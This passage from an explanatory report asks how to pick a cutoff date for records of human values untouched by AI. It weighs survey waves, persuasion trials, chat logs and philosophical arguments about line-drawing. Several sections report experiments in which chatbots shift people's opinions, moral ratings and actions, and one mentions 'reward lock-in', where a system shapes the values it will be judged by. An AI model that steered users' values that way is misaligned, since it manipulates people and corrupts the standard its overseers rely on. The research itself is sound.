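| General Social Survey | 2021 | None | ChatGPT |
| General Social Survey | 2022 | ChatGPT, a month before the end of the year | None |
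| General Social Survey | April to December 2024 | None | None |

Wave 7 of the World Values Survey is officially dated 2017–2022, but Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues' *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0* gives 2 July 2023 as the end of data collection. According to European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, the final update added interviews from India in 2023. Whether wave 7 comes before or after a candidate date therefore depends on the country. An analysis limited to answers from before ChatGPT would need to exclude the Indian ones, though keeping them would probably do little harm, since even in November 2023 only about 1.3% of the world's people used ChatGPT each week.

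Wave 8 also covers periods with very different levels of exposure to chatbots. It started with Canada and Thailand in early 2024 (World Values Survey, 2025), while the European Values Study (2023) planned the joint European fieldwork for 2026 and 2027. ChatGPT had fewer than 200 million weekly users when wave 8 began and 1.2 billion by November 2026. A difference between Canadian and German answers could partly reflect the Germans' nearly three additional years of exposure to chatbots.

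The best comparisons for ChatGPT are between rounds 10 and 11 of the European Social Survey, and between the General Social Surveys of 2022 and 2024. Because of the pandemic, some European countries replaced face-to-face interviews with self-completed questionnaires in round 10, then returned to interviews in round 11. People may answer sensitive questions differently in front of an interviewer, so this change of method can be mistaken for a change in values. The General Social Survey used a similar mix of interviews and web forms in both years, which makes it the cleaner comparison. But inflation, war and a presidential campaign also affected public opinion between 2022 and 2024.

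### Wave 7 as the human baseline

AI researchers already use wave 7 to represent human values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the wave's roughly 95,000 respondents with 106 language models, each of which answered 150,000 queries. It scored people and models on ten basic values, such as tradition, power and benevolence, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The two most different national groups were 0.484 apart on the paper's measure, and most of the models were further than that from even the most similar country.

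Zhang and colleagues use the survey data as their human baseline, but the people surveyed had lived with ranked feeds for years. That hardly matters for their main result, because a shift of a point or two in human answers would not close the large gap they found. It would matter more if a developer trained a model to match wave 7, because the model would then copy any influence feeds had already had on people's answers.

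In the same comparison, many of the advanced models gave answers closest to those of an unusual group, about 10.5% of respondents, who care a lot about excitement, power and independence. The models' answers also varied less than people's. If chatbots pull users towards the values they express, later surveys should show more people with these values and less variety overall. A different shift would be harder to attribute to chatbots, though a chatbot's answers to a questionnaire may not match the values it conveys in ordinary conversation.

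### How quickly values change

Sociologists disagree about whether adults really change their views or mostly keep the ones they grew up with. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested this with 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people answered several times between 2006 and 2014.

Three interviews with the same person can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a woman opposes legal cannabis in 2006 but supports it in 2008. If she really changed her mind, her 2010 answer should be more like her 2008 answer than her 2006 one. If she has a settled view and one of the answers reflected a passing mood, her 2006 and 2008 answers should predict her 2010 answer equally well. Kiley and Vaisey found a complicated pattern that fitted settled views somewhat better. Later work with more than 500 questions found stronger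 evidence for settled views, most of which seemed to form before adulthood.

Facebook's learned feed arrived in the middle of this period, so the results are weak evidence against a large, rapid effect of feeds on most adults' attitudes. However, the test was not designed to look for such an effect, and each person took part for only a few years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that studies that follow people for longer have found changes in their attitudes and values after major life events.

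If adults mostly keep their values, a population changes mainly as younger people replace older ones. This can be very slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has equal numbers of adults at each of 60 ages, and that nobody's values change after 18. Everyone who turns 18 after ChatGPT's launch is 10 percentage points more likely to support some view than they would have been without it. After t years, national support has moved by

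10 × t / 60 percentage points.

The change would take six years to reach a one-point threshold, so the onset would come at the end of 2028. Surveys would detect the change much later. In most countries, the World Values Survey aims for the equivalent of 1,200 randomly chosen people. By the sample-size formula used earlier, the smallest change that two waves of that size can reliably detect is about 5.7 points, which would take 34 years.

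Researchers could detect the change sooner by looking only at young adults. Among people aged 18 to 29, support would have moved by 5 points after six years, because half of them would have turned 18 since the launch. About 1,570 people of that age in each wave would be enough to detect a shift of that size. One country's sample includes only a few hundred of them, so researchers would need to combine several countries.

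This example probably makes the effect appear too early, since people who turned 18 in 2023 had grown up almost entirely without chatbots. The same delay applies to feeds. A child who was 11 when Facebook introduced learned ranking in 2011 did not enter most adult surveys until 2018. If feeds mainly affect people while they are growing up, their influence would first appear in adult surveys during wave 7, around the time Smart Compose and GPT-3 were released. It would then be easy to attribute a break in the data around 2020 to the wrong technology.

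### How far chatbots move opinions

Opinions on particular issues can change much faster. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved participants by about 12 points compared with people who had no such conversation. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

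Later training affected a model's influence more than its size did. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, while training with ten times as much computing power would add only an estimated 1.6 points. A chatbot's influence could therefore jump when its developer updates it, even if its name stays the same, so its launch date is a poor guide to when its influence became large.

A longer follow-up found that most of chatbots' effect on opinion fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The chatbots moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 2,782 of the participants were questioned again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error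 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These results allow a rough estimate for a whole country. If a single conversation still has an effect of 1.9 points several months later, just over half of all adults would need to have had one, with the chatbots all arguing for the same side, for national opinion to be one point from where it would otherwise be. Few people spend a quarter of an hour discussing one policy with a chatbot, and ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to take a side. But regular conversations could keep the effect from fading.

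Chatbots can also change what people do without a matching change in their survey answers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had a neutral conversation. The models and persuasion strategies that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most.

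### Opinions and values

An opinion is about something specific, such as rent control. A value is a general goal, such as security or equality, that a person applies to many decisions and weighs against other goals. Someone who learns that rent control reduced the supply of housing in a city may turn against the policy because they still care about poor tenants.

The persuasion trials probably changed opinions mostly by giving people facts. In the 2026 experiments, chatbots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than simply telling it to be persuasive, while telling it to frame its position in terms of the listener's own moral values worked worse. The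 large effects in these trials are therefore weak evidence that chatbots change values.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing values. Its 53 participants, recruited mainly through the University of Hong Kong, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. Among participants with both kinds of rating, the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes lasted at least two weeks, while the average rating of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed about the same.

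Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without persuasion, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as an explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the comparison of both directions. The ratings also concerned particular acts, and someone could become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness.

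The experiment by Rahman and colleagues, described earlier, did measure general priorities, using a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, but the shift it found was brief. They also cite research in which a single 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values without AI, had a detectable effect four weeks later. There is no comparable evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots shift values for that long. The European Social Survey has included a shorter version of the same questionnaire since its first round, so researchers could look for a similar shift across whole populations.

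Daily use may affect preferences that are closer to values. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to talk to an AI every day for four weeks. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, the share who preferred to confide in a human fell only slightly, from 83.1% to 81.6%. It fell further among those who discussed personal matters, whose odds of preferring a human at the end were 44% lower after adjusting for their initial preference. This preference is about whom to talk to, but a shift that lasted for years could plausibly affect how much people value friendship.

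### Falling diversity in chat logs

Chat logs record what people bring up without a researcher asking. Qiu and colleagues used logs of about 838,000 conversations, collected over a year from a website that gave 167,062 people access to ChatGPT's models. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated and used a language model to extract the concepts users mentioned. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

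The researchers arranged all the concepts in a tree, with general topics dividing into more specific ones. To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and R is the average of T divided by the size of that branch, then

diversity = 1 − log R / log T.

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If only the whole tree is large enough to contain both concepts in every pair, R is 1 and diversity is 1. If each pair fits within a branch of a thousand concepts, R is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5.

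On this measure, the trend in diversity turned down at all three model updates for which the logs had enough data. Over the whole year, though, diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and tried six versions of the analysis. All six results pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not.

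The updates may have affected what people typed, but that wouldn't mean their values changed. A user might mention fewer political ideas because she has started using the chatbot for work. The logs also contain no messages from before ChatGPT, so they can't show when its influence began.

### The missing study

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether a population's answers to a values survey changed because of AI use. The experiments either measured values for less than an hour or measured something narrower, and the large surveys were not designed to isolate the effect of AI.

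The Dutch part of the World Values Survey could provide a first test. It includes people whose answers can be compared across 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to *World Value Survey*, a project page by the researcher Mark Boukes. The first two interviews show how much each person's values were changing before ChatGPT, and the third could show whether that change sped up or reversed. An acceleration or reversal mainly among heavy chatbot users would be much better evidence of AI influence than a change in the national average.

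Even this would not settle the matter, because people who choose to use chatbots a lot may already have been changing differently from others, and the period from 2020 to 2026 includes most of the pandemic. With interviews only in 2012, 2020 and 2026, researchers also couldn't tell whether a change began in 2021 or 2025. The LISS panel, another long-running Dutch survey, could help to narrow the date. Its latest questions on politics and values ran from December 2025 to March 2026 (Elshout, 2026). Its first questions on these topics date from 2007–08, before Facebook's learned ranking, so the panel could also help to date the influence of feeds. The three interviews start too late for that.

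### When a chatbot fills in the form

Later surveys can also include answers written by AI, because people who receive a questionnaire online can ask a chatbot to answer it or let an AI agent fill in the whole form. The survey then records a model's answers as a person's values, which distorts the results just as AI-written posts distort an archive. Suppose half of the respondents answer online and a tenth of those have a chatbot answer for them, so AI writes 5% of all answers. If 50% of people hold a view but 70% of the chatbots' answers express it, the survey result is 51%. That one-point error is as large as the threshold for onset used in earlier examples, even though no one has changed their mind.

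The error would also be easy to mistake for real influence. Zhang and colleagues found that models' values are more uniform than people's and lie outside the usual human range. If chatbots filled in more of the survey forms, the responses would become less varied and move towards the models' values, as researchers would also expect if chatbots were persuading people.

Surveys are moving online just as this has become easy. The General Social Survey relied on face-to-face interviews until 2018 and now lets people answer on the web. The European Social Survey plans to interview half of its round 12 sample in person in 2025/26, while the other half answers online or by post. Round 13, in 2027/28, will have no interviewers. Questionnaires can also get a higher response rate. In the United Kingdom, UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) put the rate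 at 39% for questionnaires and 28% for interviews.

Round 12 is a useful check because it uses both methods. If the online answers are closer to a chatbot's than the interview answers are, AI may have written some of them. People may also be franker on a screen than with an interviewer, so researchers would need to compare online answers with those on paper too. People can still copy a chatbot's answers onto a paper form, but it takes more effort. From round 13 onwards there will be no interviews to compare with.

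Web surveys from after November 2022 warrant more caution than interviews from the same period, because AI may have written some of the answers. A face-to-face interview from 2024 may still record opinions that a chatbot influenced, but a person gave the answers.

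## Choosing a date and stating what it leaves out

No survey has shown when AI began to change people's values, so anyone who needs a cutoff date has to choose one on weaker evidence. Critics can always ask why the cutoff isn't a day earlier. The choice can be justified well, but the justification depends on what the date is for.

### One more day never seems to matter

The most general objection to any cutoff is a version of the sorites paradox, a puzzle that historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It appears to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either. The same argument about AI goes like this:

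1. On 1 January 1990, AI had not influenced public values.
2. If AI had not influenced public values by a given day, one more day of exposure would not have made the difference.
3. So AI has not influenced public values even today.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that such arguments work equally well backwards. If AI has influenced values by today, and going back one day never makes a difference, then it had already influenced them in 1990, and even in 1890. Since the same reasoning leads to both conclusions, it gives us no reason to accept either.

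Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Some think "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. Others think there are many acceptable places to draw the boundary, and that a statement is true only if it holds for all of them. On the second view, "AI had influenced public values by 2026" may be true and "by 1990" false, while "by 2015" is neither. Both views allow for a real difference between 1990 and 2026. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* uses the name "line-drawing fallacy" for the inference that two things are the same because nobody can draw a definite line between them.

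The definition of onset given earlier avoids the paradox. Once researchers choose a measure, a population and a threshold of, say, one percentage point, the definition is no longer vague. If AI has had an effect that large, the gap between actual and natural values must have first reached one point on a particular day, so the second premise is false. Researchers may never have enough evidence to identify that day.

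The paradox remains a practical danger for someone who keeps extending an archive. Suppose a collector decided in February 2023 to add another month of web pages whenever the share of pages with AI text had risen by less than one percentage point since the month before. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share rose from about 1.9% to 23.6% by August 2026, an average of half a point a month, so the collector would probably never have stopped.

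A similar problem comes up in the voting age debate. Cook (2013), in *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, describes Matthew Clayton's defense of a fixed age, which uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that causes pain, with a dial from 0 to 1,000. Each time he turns it up a notch, he receives $10,000 and notices no difference, but he can't turn it back down. Every step looks worthwhile, yet he ends up rich and in excruciating pain, and would prefer to be back where he started. Quinn's solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even when one more step looks like an improvement. Clayton would choose a voting age in the same way, since lowering it by a day always admits a few additional capable voters and does only imperceptible harm.

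Cook replies that Quinn's solution needs quantities that people can measure and compare, whereas age is only a proxy for the vague property of political maturity. A calendar date is also a proxy, in this case for AI influence. But defining influence as a gap in percentage points replaces the vague property with a quantity, even if surveys measure it badly. Cook's reply is therefore a good objection to a cutoff chosen without defining influence, but a much weaker one when influence has been defined this way.

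Cook would replace the minimum age with a direct test of whether a child can read and vote independently. No such test can show whether AI influenced a survey answer, so a record of values has to rely on a date.

### Arbitrary in its place or in its purpose

*Marry me a little*, an article on vagueness in law, discusses Spain's legal age of 18. Nobody matures overnight, yet the law treats someone a day short of 18 very differently from someone who has just turned 18. Courts, shops and polling stations need a clear rule for who counts as an adult, so having a boundary matters more than putting it in exactly the right place.

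A voting age of 18 years and one week would work about as well as 18, so the exact cutoff is arbitrary. The choice to use age isn't, because age is related to maturity. A rule that only people with surnames from A to M could vote would be just as precise, but surnames have nothing to do with maturity.

If the cutoff is ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, the exact day is arbitrary. The last day of 2022 would work almost as well, because the change in written English became measurable only in 2023. The reason for a cutoff would be arbitrary if an archivist chose the date because a data supplier had raised its prices that month.

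The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts speed limits with laws against careless driving, which takes too many forms for a single number to cover. A cutoff date is like a speed limit because anyone can check whether a document predates it. A rule excluding anything with significant AI influence is more like a law against careless driving. It could fit individual cases better, but two archivists would apply it differently, and a developer with an interest in the result could apply it selectively.

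*Marry me a little* also argues that good law leaves room for justified exceptions. An archivist can do the same by publishing a short list of exceptions with the date. For example, an archive of human wording with a November 2022 cutoff could exclude older machine-translated spam and admit exam essays handwritten under supervision in 2024.

### Why people settle on ChatGPT's launch

A line that people already use is easier to agree on than a new one. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled out the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18. In its opinion, in Lumen Learning's *Roper v. Simmons*, the Court conceded that a line at 18 faces the usual objections to categorical rules, but noted that society already draws the line there for many purposes.

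The economist Schelling (1980) studied how people reach agreement without talking to each other. They can settle on a focal point, an option that each person expects the other to expect. In informal tests, he offered people a hypothetical prize for choosing the same side of a coin as a partner they couldn't contact, and 36 chose heads while 6 chose tails. He also asked where they would go to meet someone in New York City without having arranged a place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, perhaps because the sample came from New Haven, Connecticut.

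A focal point has to be prominent, and it helps if it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so all met, while four others each chose a different crossroads. The launch of ChatGPT resembles the house because it was one product, released on one day and soon known around the world. Ranked feeds are more like the crossroads, since two people who agree that feeds came first may still choose different platforms. GPT-3 has a similar problem, with separate dates for its paper, limited access and general access.

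Agreeing on a date is useful because researchers can combine archives that share a cutoff, and outsiders can more easily notice if a developer moves a well-known date. People will accept a focal point even when it puts them at a disadvantage. In one of Schelling's games, one player earned $3 and the other $2 if both chose heads, and the amounts were reversed if both chose tails. Of the 22 players who would have earned more from tails, 15 still chose heads. A Yiddish archivist might likewise accept November 2022, even though many Yiddish web pages were already machine translations by then.

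But a date that is easy to agree on is not evidence that AI influence began then. Schelling writes of his puzzles that "any solution is 'correct' if enough people think so". That is true of where to meet, and roughly true of 1950 as the year from which radiocarbon laboratories count, but not of when an influence began. If feeds had already moved national opinion by two points in 2015, universal agreement on 2022 would not change that.

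Even this focal point is imprecise, because some people say "before ChatGPT" and others say "before 2022", and those cutoffs are eleven months apart.

### Values were never free of technology

A more serious objection is that there was never a clean record to preserve. Newspapers, radio, television and advertising shaped values long before Google Translate, often deliberately. Anyone who accepts opinions formed by television but rejects those formed by chatbots seems to treat one technology as part of human nature and the other as contamination. Choosing an earlier date doesn't solve this, because even in 1950, when most people had no television, radio was already shaping their values.

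This objection defeats the claim that a cutoff yields pure human values. But a developer can have the narrower aim of keeping the system it is aligning from influencing the standard that system will have to meet. A court accepts that newspapers and television have influenced its jurors' opinions, but it would still remove a juror who had discussed the case with the defendant.

If a system had already shifted the recorded values, preserving them would also preserve the system's earlier influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this danger, "reward lock-in", with the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

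For the narrower aim, the right date depends on the system. A new chatbot learns partly from text that earlier chatbots wrote, and from people who have used them, so its developer should count the influence of those chatbots. November 2022 is therefore a reasonable starting date for a chatbot. The developer of a new feed-ranking system would need a date around 2011 or earlier.

Choosing a date is harder for a company with several products, because it has to decide whether they count as one system and explain why. Google had run translation software since 2006 and machine-learned recommendations on YouTube for years before it offered a chatbot. Critics could reasonably object if its chatbot served values that its other products had helped to shape. OpenAI had no comparable history with the public before ChatGPT.

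The drawback of the narrower aim is that the record will include whatever effect ranked feeds had on people's values, and nobody knows how large that effect was.

### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to write down the use, the measure, the threshold and the population. For example, a developer might want a record of public values to align a chatbot. The measure could be the share of people who give each answer in the World Values Survey, the threshold could be one percentage point, and the population could be the adults of each country in the survey. Someone who wants human prose to train a model might instead measure the share of English web pages with AI text and set the threshold at 2%. The two could correctly choose different dates.

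The next step is to score each candidate date on how many people the system reached, whether experiments have shown that it can change opinions, what trace it left, which records exist from before it, and what a cutoff at that date would leave out. The table does this for the survey example, with ratings that are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Candidate | Exposure | Shown effect on opinions | Trace | Records before it | What the cutoff loses |
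|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, 2006 | Low: hundreds of users at first | Untested | Strong in web text in some small languages, none shown in surveys | Fair: waves 1 to 4 | Very high: nearly everything from the past two decades |
| Facebook's learned feed, 2011 | High: over a billion monthly users by 2013 | Mixed: up to about 5 points on X in 2023, none detected on Facebook in 2020 | None shown in surveys | Good: wave 5 | High: most of wave 6 and all of wave 7 |
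| Smart Compose, 2018 | Wide, but only a few words at a time | Weak: shown only for assistants set to argue one side | Slight, in the wording of experimental texts | Good: wave 6 | High: most of wave 7 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Low: mostly through other companies' products | Moderate: about 10 points when set to argue one side | Very small in news articles | Good: wave 6 and most of wave 7 | Moderate: the rest of wave 7 and most debate about the pandemic |
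| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Low at first: 1.3% of the world's people each week after a year, 15% after four | Strong in persuasion trials, though most of it fades | Strong in English text from 2023, none shown in surveys | Very good: nearly all of wave 7 | Low for now: everything since |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading because the first three columns concern how much influence a cutoff would keep out, while the last two concern its drawbacks. A date with excellent records is still a poor choice if there is no influence to keep out.

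For surveys, cutoffs of 2006 and 2020 exclude little extra influence for the amount of data they give up. A 2018 cutoff loses most of wave 7 to avoid an effect that was probably far below one point. That leaves 2011 and 2022. The main reason to choose 2011 is how many people used feeds, while the main reason to choose 2022 is how strongly chatbots can persuade. For a developer who only wants to keep chatbots from shaping their own standard, 2022 is the better choice because it keeps much more of the recent evidence. Someone who wants to exclude every widely used system that learns from data would need 2011 at the latest, and perhaps 2006.

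### How much depends on the choice

The last step is to find out whether the choice of date changes the answer. Every May, Gallup (2025) asks Americans whether they personally believe various things are morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they should be legal. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who say "morally acceptable" in two years, and n people answer each time, sampling error alone will usually produce a difference no larger than

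margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The table applies this formula, assuming 1,000 respondents a year. The years 2018, 2020 and 2022 match the last three candidates, and 2012 represents the early years of learned feeds.

| Question | Years | Morally acceptable | Change in points | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 2012 to 2018 | 54% to 67% | +13 | 4.2 |
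| Gay or lesbian relations | 2018 to 2020 | 67% to 66% | −1 | 4.1 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 2020 to 2022 | 66% to 71% | +5 | 4.1 |
| The death penalty | 2018 to 2020 | 62% to 54% | −8 | 4.3 |
| The death penalty | 2020 to 2022 | 54% to 55% | +1 | 4.4 |
| Abortion | 2012 to 2018 | 38% to 43% | +5 | 4.3 |

Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which increases the margin of error. If weighting made the margins 30% wider, the two 5-point changes would fall within them, but the changes of 13 and 8 points would still exceed them.

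The choice between two end dates can matter for one question and not for another. For views on gay or lesbian relations, ending the record in 2020 instead of 2018 makes no detectable difference, though ending it in 2018 instead of 2012 makes a large one. On the death penalty, Gallup's figures differ between 2018 and 2020 but are nearly the same in 2020 and 2022.

For some questions, the choice of start date makes little difference. The Baptist Courier's *Are Americans More Permissive on a Host of Moral Issues?* reports that the share of Americans who accepted birth control stayed within two points of 90% between 2012 and 2025, so any two years in that period differ by at most four points. Gallup likewise found that views on wearing animal fur were very similar to those in 2001, with about six in ten Americans accepting it.

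A change smaller than the margin of error is too small for these samples to detect, but it could still exceed a threshold of one point. Averaging several years reduces the margin and the effect of any one unusual year. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations was 63%, 67% and 63% in 2017, 2018 and 2019, so the 2018 figure may have been high by chance. The average rose from 64.3% in those three years to 68.7% in the next three. That 4.3-point rise is well above its margin of 2.4, while the 4-point rise from 2018 to 2022 about equals its margin.

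None of these changes measures AI influence. The first reading after ChatGPT's launch, taken in May 2023, was 64%, down from 71%. Gallup found that the fall came mainly from Republicans, whose acceptance dropped from 56% to 41% in a year, and it is hard to see why ChatGPT would have affected them so much more than Democrats. The national figure stayed at 64% in 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled.

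The choice between 2022 and a date in the late 2020s may matter more than the choice between 2020 and 2022. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* reports that from 2022 to 2026, acceptance of gambling fell from 70% to 57%, of having a baby outside marriage from 70% to 58%, and of birth control from 92% to 83%. Zeale (2026) puts acceptance of the death penalty at 52%, a record low. These polls can't show what caused the declines, but extending a record from 2022 to 2026 will give a noticeably stricter picture of American morals, whether or not AI contributed.

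### Alternatives to a single date

A researcher could instead use a range, accepting everything before 2011, rejecting everything after November 2022, and treating a finding as settled only if it holds throughout the years between. This follows the philosophical view that a vague statement is true only if it holds for every acceptable boundary. By this test, "Most Americans consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable" is settled, because every reading from 2011 to 2022 was above 50%, but "At least 60% do" is not, because the readings before 2015 were lower. A range reflects the uncertainty, but it doesn't give developers the single number they may need.

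Instead of choosing a single date, an archivist could give each year's material less weight as exposure to AI rises. *Marry me a little* draws a similar contrast between the legal age, which is a fixed cutoff, and income tax, which can rise gradually with income so that nobody has to define "rich". Weighting may work for word counts, but it works badly for opinions that are changing quickly. If the 2012 figure of 54% has full weight and the 2022 figure of 71% has half, the average is about 60%, which describes neither year. Some decisions also need a yes or no. A contract for "pre-AI data" has to specify which files qualify, just as an election official has to decide whether someone is old enough to vote.

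Separate dates for each language make sense for text, given the differences between English, Korean and Yiddish, but they work less well for surveys. If one country's record ends in 2018 and another's in 2022, a difference between them could come from the pandemic. Each extra date is also another chance to pick a convenient one.

A developer could also keep several snapshots, for example from 2010, 2018 and 2022. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best by every set of values a person could come to hold. A developer can run a similar check on snapshots. If a proposed action is best by the values of all three years, the developer doesn't have to choose one date. If the snapshots favor different actions, the AI could refer the decision to people. This is probably the best alternative for an AI system in use, although frequent referrals would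 make it slow. Comparing snapshots also can't reveal an influence present in all of them, as the influence of television presumably is.

National averages can hide some of the disagreement. In 2026, Gallup found that Democrats and Republicans differed by 46 points on gay or lesbian relations and by 55 points on abortion. A developer who compares snapshots should therefore also compare them within groups like these.

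The remaining alternative is to estimate what people would value today without AI, as the formal definition of influence requires. The simplest method is to extend an earlier trend. A straight line through the yearly figures for acceptance of gay or lesbian relations from 2012 to 2022 rises by 1.4 points a year and predicts about 74% for 2025. The actual figure was 64%. More than seven points of that ten-point gap had already appeared by May 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old, so the whole gap can't safely be attributed to AI.

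A better estimate would need a comparison group that AI had not affected. In their podcast study, Yakura and colleagues could use words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids as the comparison, but there is no equivalent group of countries. Places where few people use chatbots also tend to differ in income, age and politics. For now, such estimates are useful mainly as a check on a snapshot.

### Common mistakes

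The most common mistake is to use a date taken from changes in text, such as the break in written English in early 2023, for a claim about values. The reverse mistake is to argue that an archive from 2025 is safe for studying human vocabulary because surveys have shown no effect of AI.

A system's launch date is only the earliest date its influence could have begun, so treating it as an estimate of the onset is also a mistake.

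People may also choose the date that gives them the values they prefer. In May 2022, 71% of respondents accepted gay or lesbian relations, the highest figure in Gallup's series from 2009 to 2025. A campaigner for gay rights therefore has a reason to favour a cutoff in late 2022, and an opponent has a reason to favour 2012, when the figure was 54%. Both could defend their choice with respectable arguments about AI. The best protection is to fix the rule for choosing a date before looking at the survey answers, and to publish the results for the other dates too.

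An earlier date keeps out more AI influence, but it also records older values, so it isn't always the more cautious choice. A developer who used the 2012 figure in 2022 would have been 17 points away from what Americans said that year. If feeds caused only two or three points of that change, the 2012 figure would have been a much worse guide than the 2022 figure to what people would have thought without AI, but it would have been a better one if feeds caused most of the change. The experiments on feeds make the first possibility more likely, though they can't rule out the second.

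### Publishing the choice

Whoever fixes a date should publish the reasons together with the record. For the developer in the survey example, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Use | Aligning a chatbot |
| Measure | Share of people giving each answer in wave 7 of the World Values Survey |
| Threshold | One percentage point |
| Population | Adults in each country with interviews before the cutoff |
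| Last accepted interview | 29 November 2022 |
| Influence kept out | ChatGPT and later chatbots |
| Influence left in | Ranked feeds, machine translation, predictive text and GPT-3, as well as older media |
| Values left out | Anything people have learned or come to care about since, including through living with chatbots |
| Sensitivity test | The same questions in wave 6, which ended in 2014 |

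With this information, someone who thinks feeds mattered more than chatbots can repeat the work with an earlier date and see which answers change.
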